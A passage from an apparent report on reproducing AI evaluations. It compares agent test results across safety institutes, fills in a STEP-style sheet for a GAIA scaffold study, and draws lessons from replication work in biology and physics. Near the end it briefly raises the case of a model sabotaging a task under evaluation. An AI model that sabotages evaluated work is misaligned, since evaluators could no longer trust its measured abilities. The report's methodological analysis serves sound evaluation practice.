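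The published counts allow a rough check of how much the counting rule matters. If the excluded runs count as meeting no criteria, Singapore's correctness score for Model C on the Korean tasks falls from 89.7% to 79.0%, and the gap with Korea shrinks from 15.5 points to 4.8. The gap shrinks from 9.0 points to 2.0 for Model B but grows from 3.8 to 9.0 for Model A, so the counting rule cannot fully explain the differences. This method may also understate Singapore's scores, since an agent may have met some criteria before it was stopped.

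For all three models, exactly six criteria are missing per excluded run, which suggests that all 17 runs came from one task. The most likely task is the flight booking, where runs were longest. In Singapore's system, those runs averaged up to 59 turns, just under the limit of 60 steps.

Safety scores agreed more closely across institutes than correctness scores did, with no gap larger than 4.5 points. Safety results depend heavily on the grader, but the institutes shared a judge and kept the criteria factual. For example, they asked whether an email contained an API key (a password for software) rather than whether it contained anything sensitive. People who checked a tenth of the runs agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. These rates are for single criteria, so they are not directly comparable with the disagreement over whole runs in the 2025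 exercise.

The safety scores also leave out criteria that did not apply because the agent never reached the risky step. With Model A on Singapore's tasks, this happened for 2.1% of safety criteria in Singapore's run and 12.8% in Korea's. The two safety scores are close, but Korea's is based on fewer cases where the agent could have leaked something.

Baek and colleagues found other problems by reading transcripts. In one flight booking, the agent said it could not find the reservation details, and the simulated user invented a confirmation number and flight times. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user started acting as the assistant and offered to help the agent. These runs usually recovered after a few turns, and the role reversal did not seem to affect the scores.

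### What a sheet exchanged beforehand would have caught

If the institutes had each filled in a STEP sheet and swapped them before running anything, they would have prevented only some of these problems.

| Problem | What revealed the cause | Likely effect of exchanging sheets first |
|---|---|---|
| Low GSM8K score in Singapore | Code, logs and transcripts | Different token limits visible; extraction fault visible only with a check on the output |
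| Different SQuAD2.0 scores | Written settings | Different prompts visible, but the gap remains |
| Disputed safety verdicts | Human marking and conversation | Helpful only for cases someone has already met |
| Wrong file name and failed download | Transcripts | None, unless someone first solves each task in the test system |
| Different treatment of unfinished runs | Written limits and published counts | A common rule, if the sheet asks for one |
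| Invented flight details | Transcripts | None the first time; a warning for later testers |
| Model B's 23-point gap | Not yet explained | Unknown |

STEP's column for validation and expected outcome would probably have helped most. For GSM8K, the expected outcome could have been that nearly every answer contains a readable total. Singapore could then have noticed cut-off or misread answers in its first batch, before it had anyone else's score to compare with. For the hacking tasks, the entry could have required a person or a script to solve each task once inside the virtual machine. That would have exposed the wrong file name before any model attempted the task.

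Settings can also look more comparable on a list than they are. Singapore would have listed "60 steps" and Korea "150 messages". As Baek and colleagues point out, one step can produce several messages, so the two limits don't convert neatly. The institutes would still have had to talk about what each limit was for and what to do with a run that reached it.

The network's July 2026 guidance does not cover agent evaluations, but UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members will next work on common practices, with particular attention to agents.

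To explain the gap for Model B, Singapore and Korea could swap code and rerun the tasks. If Korea got about 58% with Singapore's code, the cause would be in the code, and the two groups could replace one component at a time until the score changed. If Korea still got about 35%, they would have to look outside the code, at factors such as the model's host, the date of the run or how staff set up the machines.

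## A STEP sheet for an AI evaluation, and the templates that already exist

When the institutes' scores disagreed, their staff had to work out what each had done from code, logs and transcripts. A STEP sheet would put much of that information in one place beforehand. The GAIA study of scaffolds is a good test case because Starace describes its faults in unusual detail as well as its settings.

### The GAIA study as a STEP sheet

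The sheet below is a new illustration covering Starace's whole study, with five models in three scaffolds. Starace did not use STEP, and nobody has tested whether the sheet would help a second laboratory. Entries marked "suggested" are additions, and the rest come from Starace's paper. Inspect is the testing program Starace used, and a patch is a small change to existing software.

| Task | Materials and equipment | Parameters and ranges | Issues, warnings, troubleshooting and difficulties | Validation and expected outcome |
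|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the models | Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5; GPT-5.5; Gemini 3.1 Pro; fixed versions of all but Gemini | Reasoning mode off | The plan had reasoning on, but its cost was unpredictable; Gemini's preview version may change | Suggested: the server returns the version name requested |
| Load the tasks | GAIA validation questions; published list of question IDs | 53 easier and 86 harder questions, three attempts each | The answers are public, so models may have memorised some | Suggested: all 139 IDs match the list |
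| Set the prompt and scaffold | ReAct with its default prompt; two planning scaffolds with published prompts | Same four tools in both planning scaffolds; ReAct has a browser instead of web search, and no text editor | In reruns only, the software drops the oldest tool output when a conversation exceeds 200,000 tokens | Suggested: each tool returns a result when called once |
| Start the environment | Inspect 0.3.217 with a patched connection to Gemini; patched Anthropic client | Shell and Python run in a sandbox | Upgrading or reinstalling either package erases its patch | A question that crashed with Gemini before the patch now runs to the end |
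| Run | Script that reruns crashed attempts but never wrong answers | 6,255 attempts | 314 ended after a fault with Anthropic's web tool; credit ran out twice, and the server rejected 1,446 requests | 5,907 attempts finished (94%), including all with Gemini and GPT-5.5 |
| Grade | GAIA's official scoring code, unchanged | Correct or incorrect | Attempts that reach the time limit without an answer count as wrong | Suggested: the code accepts a known correct answer and rejects a wrong one |
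| Average | Released analysis code | Mean accuracy, with 95% intervals from 5,000 resamples of the questions | Report scores with and without the attempts hit by the fault | Correct, wrong and failed attempts add up to the number planned |

Some entries affect one another, as the tape and the heating temperature do in the graphene example. In the GAIA study, some conversations became too long for the models to read, especially with Haiku and Sonnet, whose limit was 200,000 tokens, so Starace had the software drop the oldest tool output. The unrecognised error code that ended many Claude attempts first appeared midway through the study, apparently when a model tried to open a web address that was no longer in the conversation.

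The remedy for long conversations therefore probably helped cause the fault. Starace patched Anthropic's client software to accept the code, but the web page still did not open, and attempts kept ending early. A laboratory that copied the scaffold row and skipped the run row would adopt the remedy without knowing about its likely side effect.

The software version can also be misleading. A laboratory that installs Inspect 0.3.217 gets the unpatched program, which stops with an error message when Gemini's own web search is combined with the other tools. The laboratory would notice this immediately, and Starace has released the patched files. A second laboratory would find it much harder to discover a patch that changed scores without causing an error.

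A STEP sheet needs to state the reasoning setting even when reasoning is off. Starace's runs didn't specify one, which Inspect treats as off. A laboratory that left the setting blank in a different program could get reasoning by default.

Starace's methods section still omits the temperature, the length of the time limit and the exact container image. The released configuration files may contain these details, but a second laboratory would have to check. In 28 cases, all on the same two GAIA questions, a content filter blocked the model's response. Starace could not tell what had triggered the filter because the logs did not keep the model's unfinished reasoning. The troubleshooting column could include an instruction to save that reasoning.

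The expected-outcome column could have exposed the largest faults early. When the credit ran out, every rejected request used zero tokens and zero working time, so a rule that each attempt must use some tokens would have flagged the first one. The web fault was less obvious. With Opus in the planner-then-executor scaffold, only 205 of 258 attempts on the harder questions finished, while with Gemini all 258 did. If about 99% of attempts should finish, a batch of 50 should contain no more than one or two failures, but at Opus's rate it would contain about ten. Checking only the first batch would have missed the problem, though, because the server started returning the new code after the study was under way.

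### What STREAM requires

McCaslin and colleagues proposed the STREAM reporting standard in August 2025. It is for readers who want to judge a developer's claim about chemical or biological risk and may never run the test, whereas a STEP sheet is for those who want to repeat the work. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and developers are given a three-page form.

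| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report must include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How closely graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active |
| Model performance | 3 | Number of runs and margin of error |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people scored on the test, or why there is no comparison |
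| Results interpretation | 5 | How long the safety team had to consider the results |

Some criteria are alternatives, so an evaluation with a judging model and a human baseline, for example, has to meet 23 of the 28. A reviewer gives one point for each criterion a report satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. To check that reviewers would apply the criteria consistently, the group had five people use a near-final version to score two real model reports, and then clarified the wording.

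All the information has to be in the developer's report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives human scores and the developer's report does not repeat them, the report fails that criterion. This is stricter than STEP's worked example, which refers readers to another paper for how to make the polymer stamp.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can comply even if the evaluation in it is badly flawed, as long as it gives outsiders enough information to see the flaws. A high STREAM score is therefore not evidence that a model is safe, or that a second laboratory would get the same result.

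The elicitation criteria are the most useful for someone trying to rerun a test. Full credit requires the sampling settings, the limits on time and tokens, a description of how the testers designed the prompts, and examples of the prompts if possible. But examples don't give a second laboratory the exact prompt file, and a difference as small as a line break can change a score. STREAM also lets testers who use an open-source scaffold, such as Inspect's ReAct agent, simply name it. Without a version number, a second laboratory could install a later release that behaves differently.

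### Troubleshooting and expected outcomes

None of STREAM's 28 criteria specifically covers faults that testers found while running the model. A developer could leave Starace's web fault out of the report and still get full marks. The standard does require developers to disclose problems during the human baseline, such as poorly motivated participants. The closest requirement for the model is to say, where relevant, how much refusals affected the test.

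STREAM is stronger on expected results, but only for the final score. In one of its example answers, a fictional developer decides in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. This prevents the developer from moving the threshold after seeing the score, but it does not show whether the test worked. Suppose a model would score 65%, but a fault in the environment turns one in ten of its correct answers into failures. Its score falls to 58.5%, and the developer rules out an ability that the model has. A STEP-style check on each stage would make such a threshold safer to use.

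Other templates have similar gaps. Caut and colleagues proposed prompt cards, which adapt model cards, a common format for describing a trained model, to document prompts. Each prompt card has ten sections, including one for caveats and recommendations, but none for troubleshooting or for the output to expect at each stage.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) proposes a run manifest, a structured file that a testing program writes automatically at the end of a run. It includes counts of six types of failure: refusals, endless loops, tool errors, environment errors, timeouts and wrong results. These counts would have shown the web fault in the GAIA study, but not its cause or remedy.

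| Template | Faults and remedies | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| STEP | For every step | For every step |
| STREAM | Refusals, and problems with the human baseline | Thresholds for the final score |
| Prompt cards | General caveats | No section |
| Run manifest | Number of failures of each type | No field |

Official guidance comes closer to STEP's troubleshooting column. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes a section on debugging in its July 2026 document, and advises testers who refine a protocol by trial and error to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Such a record would have included Starace's decisions to switch reasoning off and shorten long conversations. It would list changes in the order they happened, which would help a reviewer who suspects that the testers tuned the protocol to get a particular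 score. Someone rerunning the test would probably prefer STEP's arrangement, with each warning next to the step it concerns.

NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, covers agents as well as language models. Its three sections deal with choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The network's document from July still links to that first draft.

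The European Union's code of practice goes further for developers that follow it. According to the network, an appendix to its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (meaning that results carry over to real-world conditions) and reproducibility. A completed STEP sheet could support a developer's claim of reproducibility, but a matching score from an independent laboratory would be much better evidence.

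### Logs, manifests and runnable code

Software can record most of these details automatically. Inspect saves a log of every attempt, from which Starace extracted tool calls, token counts and running times. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines each that make two open-source agents produce a manifest. Once a team has installed such a patch, each further record takes almost no work, unlike a sheet written by hand.

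Automatically generated records can still contain nonsensical values. Moghadasi and Ghaderi supply a program that checks whether a manifest has the required fields and whether each holds the right type of data, but they point out that it would accept a temperature of 999. They deliberately left out plausibility checks so that readers could judge for themselves what is wrong and what is merely odd.

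If a laboratory publishes runnable code, that code is better than a written sheet for most of STEP's parameters column. It contains the exact prompts, tool settings and scoring rules, and it avoids the kind of error that Sarkar found, where the documentation gave one tolerance and the program used another.

But the code may not specify the environment it runs in. Testers often identify a container image by a tag, a name that its owner can later attach to a different image. A digest is a string computed from the image's contents, so it changes if they do. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, gave no digest in its set-up instructions when Moghadasi and Ghaderi checked. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning problems, gives instructions for building the image, but two laboratories that follow them will get images with different digests. The images may behave identically, but the second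 laboratory cannot confirm that from the digests.

People also take steps that the code does not record. When Starace's credit ran out, the rejected requests filled 156 log files, which Starace set aside before the analysis. This was reasonable because no model had received those requests. But the released logs exclude these files, so an outsider could not tell from the logs that there had been 1,446 rejections or that credit had run out. The paper's appendix explains this, but a second laboratory with only the code could run out of credit in the same way.

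Code also doesn't usually show which settings matter. The 200,000-token limit and the number of resamples are both numbers in a program. Lowering the token limit can end an attempt early, while moderately changing the number of resamples would barely alter the error bars. A person has to explain the difference, as Jessen and Bøggild do when they say that the angle of the tweezers doesn't matter but the ten-second limit does.

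A second laboratory also needs to know how close its score should be to the original. Starace gives a 95% interval for each score but calculates it by resampling the questions, so the interval includes the uncertainty from having chosen these 53 or 86 questions instead of others. A laboratory that reruns the same questions should usually get a score much closer to the original than the width of the interval implies. This narrower range can be estimated from the three attempts at each question, and the sheet could give it as the expected outcome.

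Published code also doesn't help once a developer withdraws a private model. When Google retires the Gemini preview, outsiders will have only Starace's paper and saved outputs to check that part of the study.

The most practical arrangement is probably for software to fill in the settings and testers to write the warnings and expected outcomes. Those last two are the entries that took investigation in the GAIA study, and the existing AI templates mostly lack them.

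### How much testers disclose today

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two reported SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model that differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon reading both reports and the benchmark's code and still could not tell which score to cite. The testers had used different scaffolds, and the benchmark's maintainers had since changed which version of the official scaffold a given label referred to.

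For the audit, they read twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, along with each benchmark's public code page. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and four are older ones with fixed questions, such as GSM8K. They scored each paper on up to five fields, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Older static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, questions and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
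| Scaffold, tools and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave a digest for its environment or reported how many tokens or how much time or money its runs used. Resource use matters for reproduction because it can reveal how much a tester put into extra attempts. AgentBench scored highest of the eight, at 0.70, and included a table of failures by type. The SWE-bench and GAIA papers both scored 0.20.

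By Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own figures, the scaffold field, which applies only to agents, slightly raises the agent average, which would be 0.36 without it. They suggest that the field lowers the average. Much of the gap between agent and static benchmarks comes from cost, which was scored inconsistently. MBPP, a set of short programming problems, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training. SWE-bench also reported training time but got zero because it gave no cost for running the test. Scoring MBPP the same way would reduce the static benchmark average from 0.66 to 0.59, still well above the agent average.

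The sample is small and includes only papers that introduce benchmarks, and one person scored each paper once. Later reports of a new model's score on SWE-bench may describe the scaffold better than the original paper, which came out before most SWE-bench scaffolds existed. The audit is therefore better evidence of what benchmark creators left out than of what developers now report.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is a much larger audit of papers that test language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. It identified 18,574 such papers from 2022 to 2026 and obtained readable full texts for 4,766. The table shows how many of the full texts reported each setting, counting only papers to which the setting applied.

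| Setting | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Reasoning mode on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Tool use | 5.6% |
| Every applicable configuration setting | 1.2% |

The date researchers used a model is one of the easiest details to record, and if the model is silently updated, it is the only clue to which version they used. Yet more than four in five papers omit it. It appeared in 28% of medical papers and 5% of coding papers. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues that found a higher rate in leading medical journals, where 50.9% of 159 papers gave the date.

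The share of papers that reported every applicable configuration setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. This measure is strict, since a paper fails it by omitting one setting. A language model extracted the information, so some judgements will be wrong, and papers with available full texts may differ from the rest. Still, errors of a few percentage points would not change the finding that most of these evaluations cannot be rerun from the paper alone.

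Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for evaluations that existing medical guidelines do not cover. They want journals to enforce it and funders to make grants conditional on disclosure. They acknowledge that a checklist shows only what authors reported. It cannot show whether unreported settings would have changed the results.

### Hazardous details, private questions and trade secrets

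Some omissions are deliberate. A complete public sheet for a biological weapons test could include questions and answers that would help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues show one way to handle this in a fictional report. They print a question about modifying a pathogen, black out the pathogen and the key steps, and note that the question is slightly harder than average for the test. This lets readers judge what sort of task it is without learning how to do it.

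STREAM does not deduct points for withholding such details if the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and that body adds a statement to the report. A STEP sheet could use the same rule, but it would need to label the field "withheld" so that readers can tell withheld details from forgotten ones.

Testers also keep questions private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. GAIA's validation answers are public, and Starace acknowledges that some of the high scores on the easier questions may come from memorisation. GAIA also has a test set with hidden answers, on which Starace planned to submit results but did not. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has set up a testing programme that uses unseen data, initially for models that process images as well as text. Private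 questions reduce the risk of memorisation, but they make a score harder to reproduce because only the organisation that holds them, or a laboratory it trusts, can rerun the test.

Prompts and scaffolds may be trade secrets. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's manifest partly solves this problem, since it can hold a hash of the standing instructions instead of the text. A hash, like an image digest, is a code computed from a file. If a developer shares its prompt confidentially with two laboratories, each can publish the hash, and readers can check that both used the same prompt without reading it. This doesn't help a laboratory that never receives the prompt.

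An outside body may confirm only that the withheld details exist, or it may judge whether they support the developer's conclusion. It tests reproducibility only if it reruns the test and reports its own score. The Beijing graphene group offered Bøggild this strongest form of evidence when it showed that independent researchers had already repeated its work.

Access to confidential material can help reviewers find weak evidence even if they don't rerun the evaluation. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR criticised the sample size and questions in a survey about how people at Anthropic used its models. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic had shared in confidence, including the survey questions and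 five passages missing from the public version. A reader of the public report would have had much less basis for that criticism.

A report can also include a short statement of how much its omissions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions.

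Such a statement does not let readers check the withheld evidence. For its updated review of Anthropic's report, METR also saw confidential results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. Another evaluator would need the same access to check METR's interpretation of them.

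## Whether checklists and shared protocols have worked in other sciences

Biologists and medical researchers have used reporting checklists and common protocols for longer than AI testers have, and some have measured how these affect reporting or agreement between results.

### A checklist request at PLOS ONE

Many journals endorse ARRIVE, a set of guidelines from 2010 on what to report about experiments on live animals, but endorsement alone has done little to improve the papers. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested a stronger measure, in which the journal asked authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist and give the page on which they had dealt with each item. Between March and June 2015, they randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE to either this request or the journal's usual process. Authors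 who ignored the request got one reminder, after which the manuscript went ahead anyway. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

The journal accepted 672 of the papers, 340 from the usual-process group and 332 from the checklist group. Two trained assessors scored each paper without knowing its group. No paper met all 38 items. The median paper met 36.8% of applicable items in the usual-process group and 39.5% in the checklist group.

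| What the paper reported | Usual process | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| Husbandry, such as food, lighting and temperature | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Whether animals were assigned to groups at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Whether whoever measured the outcome knew the animal's group | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| Which animals the researchers excluded | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| A sample size calculation | 3.5% | 7.6% |

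Of the 38 items, only husbandry showed a statistically significant improvement in reporting. Reporting was more common in the checklist group for 29 items and less common for 6, mostly by a few percentage points. The checklist may therefore have had a small general effect, but the trial could not confirm this because Hair and colleagues had planned it to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a single item.

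Reporting of husbandry may have improved most because authors can quickly add details of the animals' food and lighting to a finished manuscript. A sample size calculation has to be done before the experiment, and authors who did not randomise may prefer not to mention it. AI testers would probably find it similarly easy to add the date of a run, but awkward to state how many scaffolds they tried before reporting the best one.

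Hair and colleagues point to better results at ten Nature journals that made a different checklist compulsory when authors first revised a paper. Reporting in those journals improved significantly compared with that in similar journals. Reporting also seems to be better in medical journals that endorse CONSORT, the checklist for clinical trials. But it is often unclear what those journals do to enforce it, and they may be stricter in other ways too.

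Enforcement should be easier for AI evaluations than it was for Hair and colleagues, who needed two people to read every paper. The readers' agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.90 on whether the title named the species to slightly worse than chance on whether the authors had specified the unit of analysis. For an AI evaluation, a program can compare a reported temperature or token limit with the log of the run, which would catch false entries as well as missing ones.

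In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, added a checklist to its submission process. Authors answer questions about details such as the range of settings they tried, the number of runs and the computers they used. NeurIPS introduced the checklist together with a policy encouraging authors to release their code and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce the results of accepted papers. Any later improvement in reproducibility could have come from any of the three, and there was no comparison group of authors who went without the checklist.

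### What 193 cancer experiments left out

The PLOS ONE trial examined what papers stated but did not test whether anyone could repeat the work. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that none of the 193 was described in enough detail to write a full protocol without asking the original authors. The team judged that about half (99) needed at least moderate clarification. One experiment that needed little clarification still lacked catalogue numbers, the cell density at one step and some settings for a chemical measurement.

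The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and gave no help or did not reply for 32%. One reply to a request for details was that "a standard procedure was used". Authors who were asked more questions were only slightly less helpful (a correlation of −0.20), so workload explains little of the variation in helpfulness. A sheet completed at publication would provide details without relying on authors' willingness to answer questions years later.

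The team then wrote out each protocol, sent it to the original authors for comment and had a journal's reviewers approve it before any laboratory work began, which is more than most templates require. Laboratories started 76 experiments this way, and 51 of them (67%) still needed changes after work began. The team could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those 51.

One protocol required at least 80% of the cancer cells to carry an inserted gene before the laboratory put them into mice. The laboratory obtained new cells and followed the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80% and stopped as the costs rose. The threshold could not make the step succeed, but it prevented a meaningless test of the original claim, as STEP's expected-outcome column should.

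In another experiment, researchers planned to give mice a drug once their tumours glowed brightly enough. The mice became ill, but their tumours did not glow enough. The team selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find new timings and completed the experiment. An AI tester who finds that a tool fails in a new environment can often repair it and start again the same day, whereas in the cancer project the average time from choosing a paper to publishing the replication was 197 weeks.

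### Whether better documentation led to matching results

The project finished 50 experiments from 23 papers. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compared the results with the originals. For 112 effects with numerical results, it applied five tests of agreement, such as whether the new result was statistically significant in the same direction. Only 51 of them (46%) passed three or more. Where the original paper had reported a positive effect, the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller.

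The team also checked whether replications succeeded more often when the original authors had given better clarifications or shared their materials. Neither made a consistent, significant difference. This is the closest the project came to testing whether documentation makes results agree, but the test is weak. It could not include experiments that stopped for lack of information or materials, and the rest all had a reviewed protocol, so their documentation differed fairly little.

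Good documentation also cannot make a result reproducible if it was partly luck, such as a measurement from the best device in a batch or the best of 20 scaffold scores. A complete sheet would still help, because the second laboratory could stop looking for a missing setting and conclude that the first score was too high.

### Agreeing on when a worm is dead

In 2013 the US National Institute on Aging set up a programme to find drugs that lengthen the lives of *Caenorhabditis* worms, which normally live about three weeks. Three laboratories, at the Buck Institute, Rutgers University and the University of Oregon, run the same tests. Staff put 50 worms on each dish, prod them with a platinum wire and record when they stop responding. *Automated lifespan determination across Caenorhabditis strains and species* notes that this method takes training.

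*NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program* (Driscoll, Sedore and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratories spent nearly two years getting their results to agree. The teams bought agar, the jelly the worms live on, from the same production lots. They used the same model of incubator, kept at 20 °C and 80% humidity, and matched their sterilising routines. They also had to agree on what counted as dead, and discovered that they were recording the day of death in slightly different ways, so two laboratories could have reported different lifespans for identical worms. Singapore and South Korea had a similar problem when they treated unfinished AI agent runs differently.

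The next table breaks down the remaining variation in lifespan. The first column of figures comes from *Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds* (Lucanic, Plummer and colleagues, 2017), which followed about 21,000 untreated worms of 22 strains. The second comes from Driscoll and colleagues, who combined all the programme's published drug tests that were scored by hand. The second column adds up to 101% because of rounding.

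| Source of variation | Untreated worms | Drug tests |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between laboratories | About 8% | 2% |
| Differences between trials, staff and dishes within a laboratory | 15% | 15% |
| Genetic differences | 20% | 25% |
| Differences between individual worms | 57% | 59% |

Untreated worms lived equally long, on average, in all three laboratories. Nearly all of the 8% came from particular strains that lived longer in one laboratory than in another. In the drug tests, differences between laboratories made up only about an eighth of the variation from how people ran the tests (2 of 17 points). Most of the disagreement between two laboratories would also appear if one laboratory repeated its own test.

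This is good evidence that separate laboratories can agree very closely, but it is harder to say how much the written protocol contributed. In Buck Institute's *Longevity-promoting superstar gets revealed in Caenorhabditis reproducibility project* (2017), Monica Driscoll, who leads the Rutgers laboratory, credits documenting everything "in unprecedented detail". The laboratories also shared materials, equipment and a central database, and their scientists still talk every week. The programme has not published a figure for how much results varied between laboratories before these measures, so nobody can calculate how much the variation shrank or which measure helped most.

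Some variation had no known cause. In one strain, whole groups of worms either died early or lived long, with few in between. Lucanic and colleagues found no sign that the experimenter, site, batch of materials or overall temperature was responsible. The laboratories could only repeat the test at different times and report the spread, as AI testers have to do when they use a shared server.

Agreement also depended on the scoring method. Thioflavin T, a dye, lengthened worms' lives in all three laboratories when people scored the worms. The effect disappeared on automated scanners, because their light damaged the dye, and returned when the team added a filter. Another compound, alpha-ketoglutarate, worked in the manual test but not on the scanners, for unknown reasons. Three laboratories that shared only the manual protocol would have reproduced one another's results without learning that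 these depended on how they scored the worms, and AI laboratories that share one scaffold take the same risk.

Sharing should be much easier in AI. The US, UK and Singapore institutes closed most of their gap on GSM8K during a two-month exercise because they could send each other code in moments. Hosted models are an exception, because an outside tester cannot reserve a private model and the exact system that serves it the way the worm laboratories could set aside agar from a single lot.

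### Skill that did not reach the page

The worm researchers had to describe procedures they all knew how to perform. A written description may not be enough when one laboratory has a skill that another lacks. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) uses "tacit knowledge" for abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into words or diagrams. In a study published in 1974, Collins followed laboratories trying to build a new type of laser and found that none succeeded from written sources alone.

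The later case concerns a measurement on sapphire, a candidate material for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors. A crystal's quality factor, Q, describes how slowly its vibrations die away after someone sets it ringing:

Q = πfτ

Here f is the frequency and τ is the time the vibration takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting size. At 40,000 vibrations a second, a Q of 100 million means the vibration takes about 13 minutes to shrink that much. A group at Moscow State University had reported values up to 400 million for about 20 years, but no Western laboratory had measured a value above about 50 million until 1999.

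In 1998 physicists from the University of Glasgow spent a week in Moscow. A Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading. Chekhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of suspending it over three weeks but never measured more than about 20 million. Chekhov then checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned in 1999 with another crystal, and after a week the group measured more than 100 million.

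The crystal hangs in a loop of thread, which must absorb as little of the crystal's energy as possible. The Moscow group wrote in a published account that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but did not specify how much to use. In Glasgow, Chekhov greased the thread with lard or by running it behind his ear. With practice, the Glasgow physicists learned to judge from the band of grease left on the crystal whether there was enough.

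They also learned to be patient. Before the visits, they would have accepted a reading that stayed the same all morning, whereas Chekhov kept making tiny adjustments for days. He saved time elsewhere by using a weaker vacuum for trial runs, which halved the pumping time, and by hanging the crystal on a much shorter thread.

A STEP sheet could have included most of this. The length of the thread, the vacuum for trial runs and the advice to keep adjusting are easy to write down, once someone realises that another laboratory needs them. The right amount of grease is more a matter of practice, like the pressure for rubbing down tape in STEP's worked example. The Glasgow group also lost three weeks to a mislabelled crystal, which was a recording error, not a lack of skill.

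Personal contact was not always essential. Collins mentions a brief report in July 1999 from an Australian group that said it had repeated the Moscow result independently, using a tungsten wire instead of thread. The two case studies show how a detailed method can leave out things its authors no longer notice, but they cannot show how often written methods fail.

Collins suggests that papers state how hard a result was to get. In his made-up example, a group reports that its first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs. Knowing this would help readers avoid giving up too soon. If each run had an independent one-in-seven chance of success, a laboratory that stopped after three runs would fail 63% of the time. The numbers would fit in STEP's troubleshooting column.

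### What copying software can replace

Collins's objection is weaker for AI evaluations than for sapphire measurements, because a second laboratory can copy a scaffold in seconds. It can then run the scaffold without the skill of the engineers who tuned it, even if the tuning took weeks. This holds only if the copy is complete, and copies of research software have often been incomplete.

*Quantifying Reproducibility in Computational Biology* describes an attempt to repeat the method of one published paper. The attempt took several months and required new software and newer versions of old software. The researchers concluded that only experts in the field could have repeated the whole method. Kenall, Edmunds and colleagues (2015), in *Better reporting for better research*, put the effort at 280 hours and note that Phil Bourne, who led it, was repeating work from his own laboratory. Containers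 and AI agents would probably make the work faster today.

Copying prompts and tools exactly is enough to reproduce elicitation only while the model stays the same. When a new model comes out, someone has to tune them again, and two teams may not do it equally well. A strong model can supply some of that skill by writing a scaffold from instructions that any laboratory can copy, though Qian and colleagues' repeated builds show how much the results can vary.

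Collins points out that a badly hung sapphire crystal loses energy, so mistakes tend to make Q too low and seldom too high. Most mistakes in elicitation, such as a broken tool or a search that stops early, also lower the score. If two competent laboratories report 50% and 70% for the same model, the higher figure is therefore usually the better guide to what it can do, once they have ruled out leaked answers, a lenient grader and selection of the best of many attempts. This rule doesn't apply to safety scores, because a fault can make a model look safer, as when it stops the model before the risky step, or less safe, as when a simulator changes the task into something worse.

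Reading transcripts is the hardest part of an evaluation to reproduce. Two laboratories can have identical files and still disagree about whether a model sabotaged a task or misunderstood it. Training assessors is a partial remedy. In the PLOS ONE trial, Hair and colleagues trained theirs on ten papers with model answers and explanations. To qualify, outside assessors had to get at least 80% of the answers right on three papers in a row, with no mistakes on the most important items. Of 360 people who registered, 47 completed the training. Even so, the two assessors of each paper agreed on at least 80% of the questions for only 72% of the papers.

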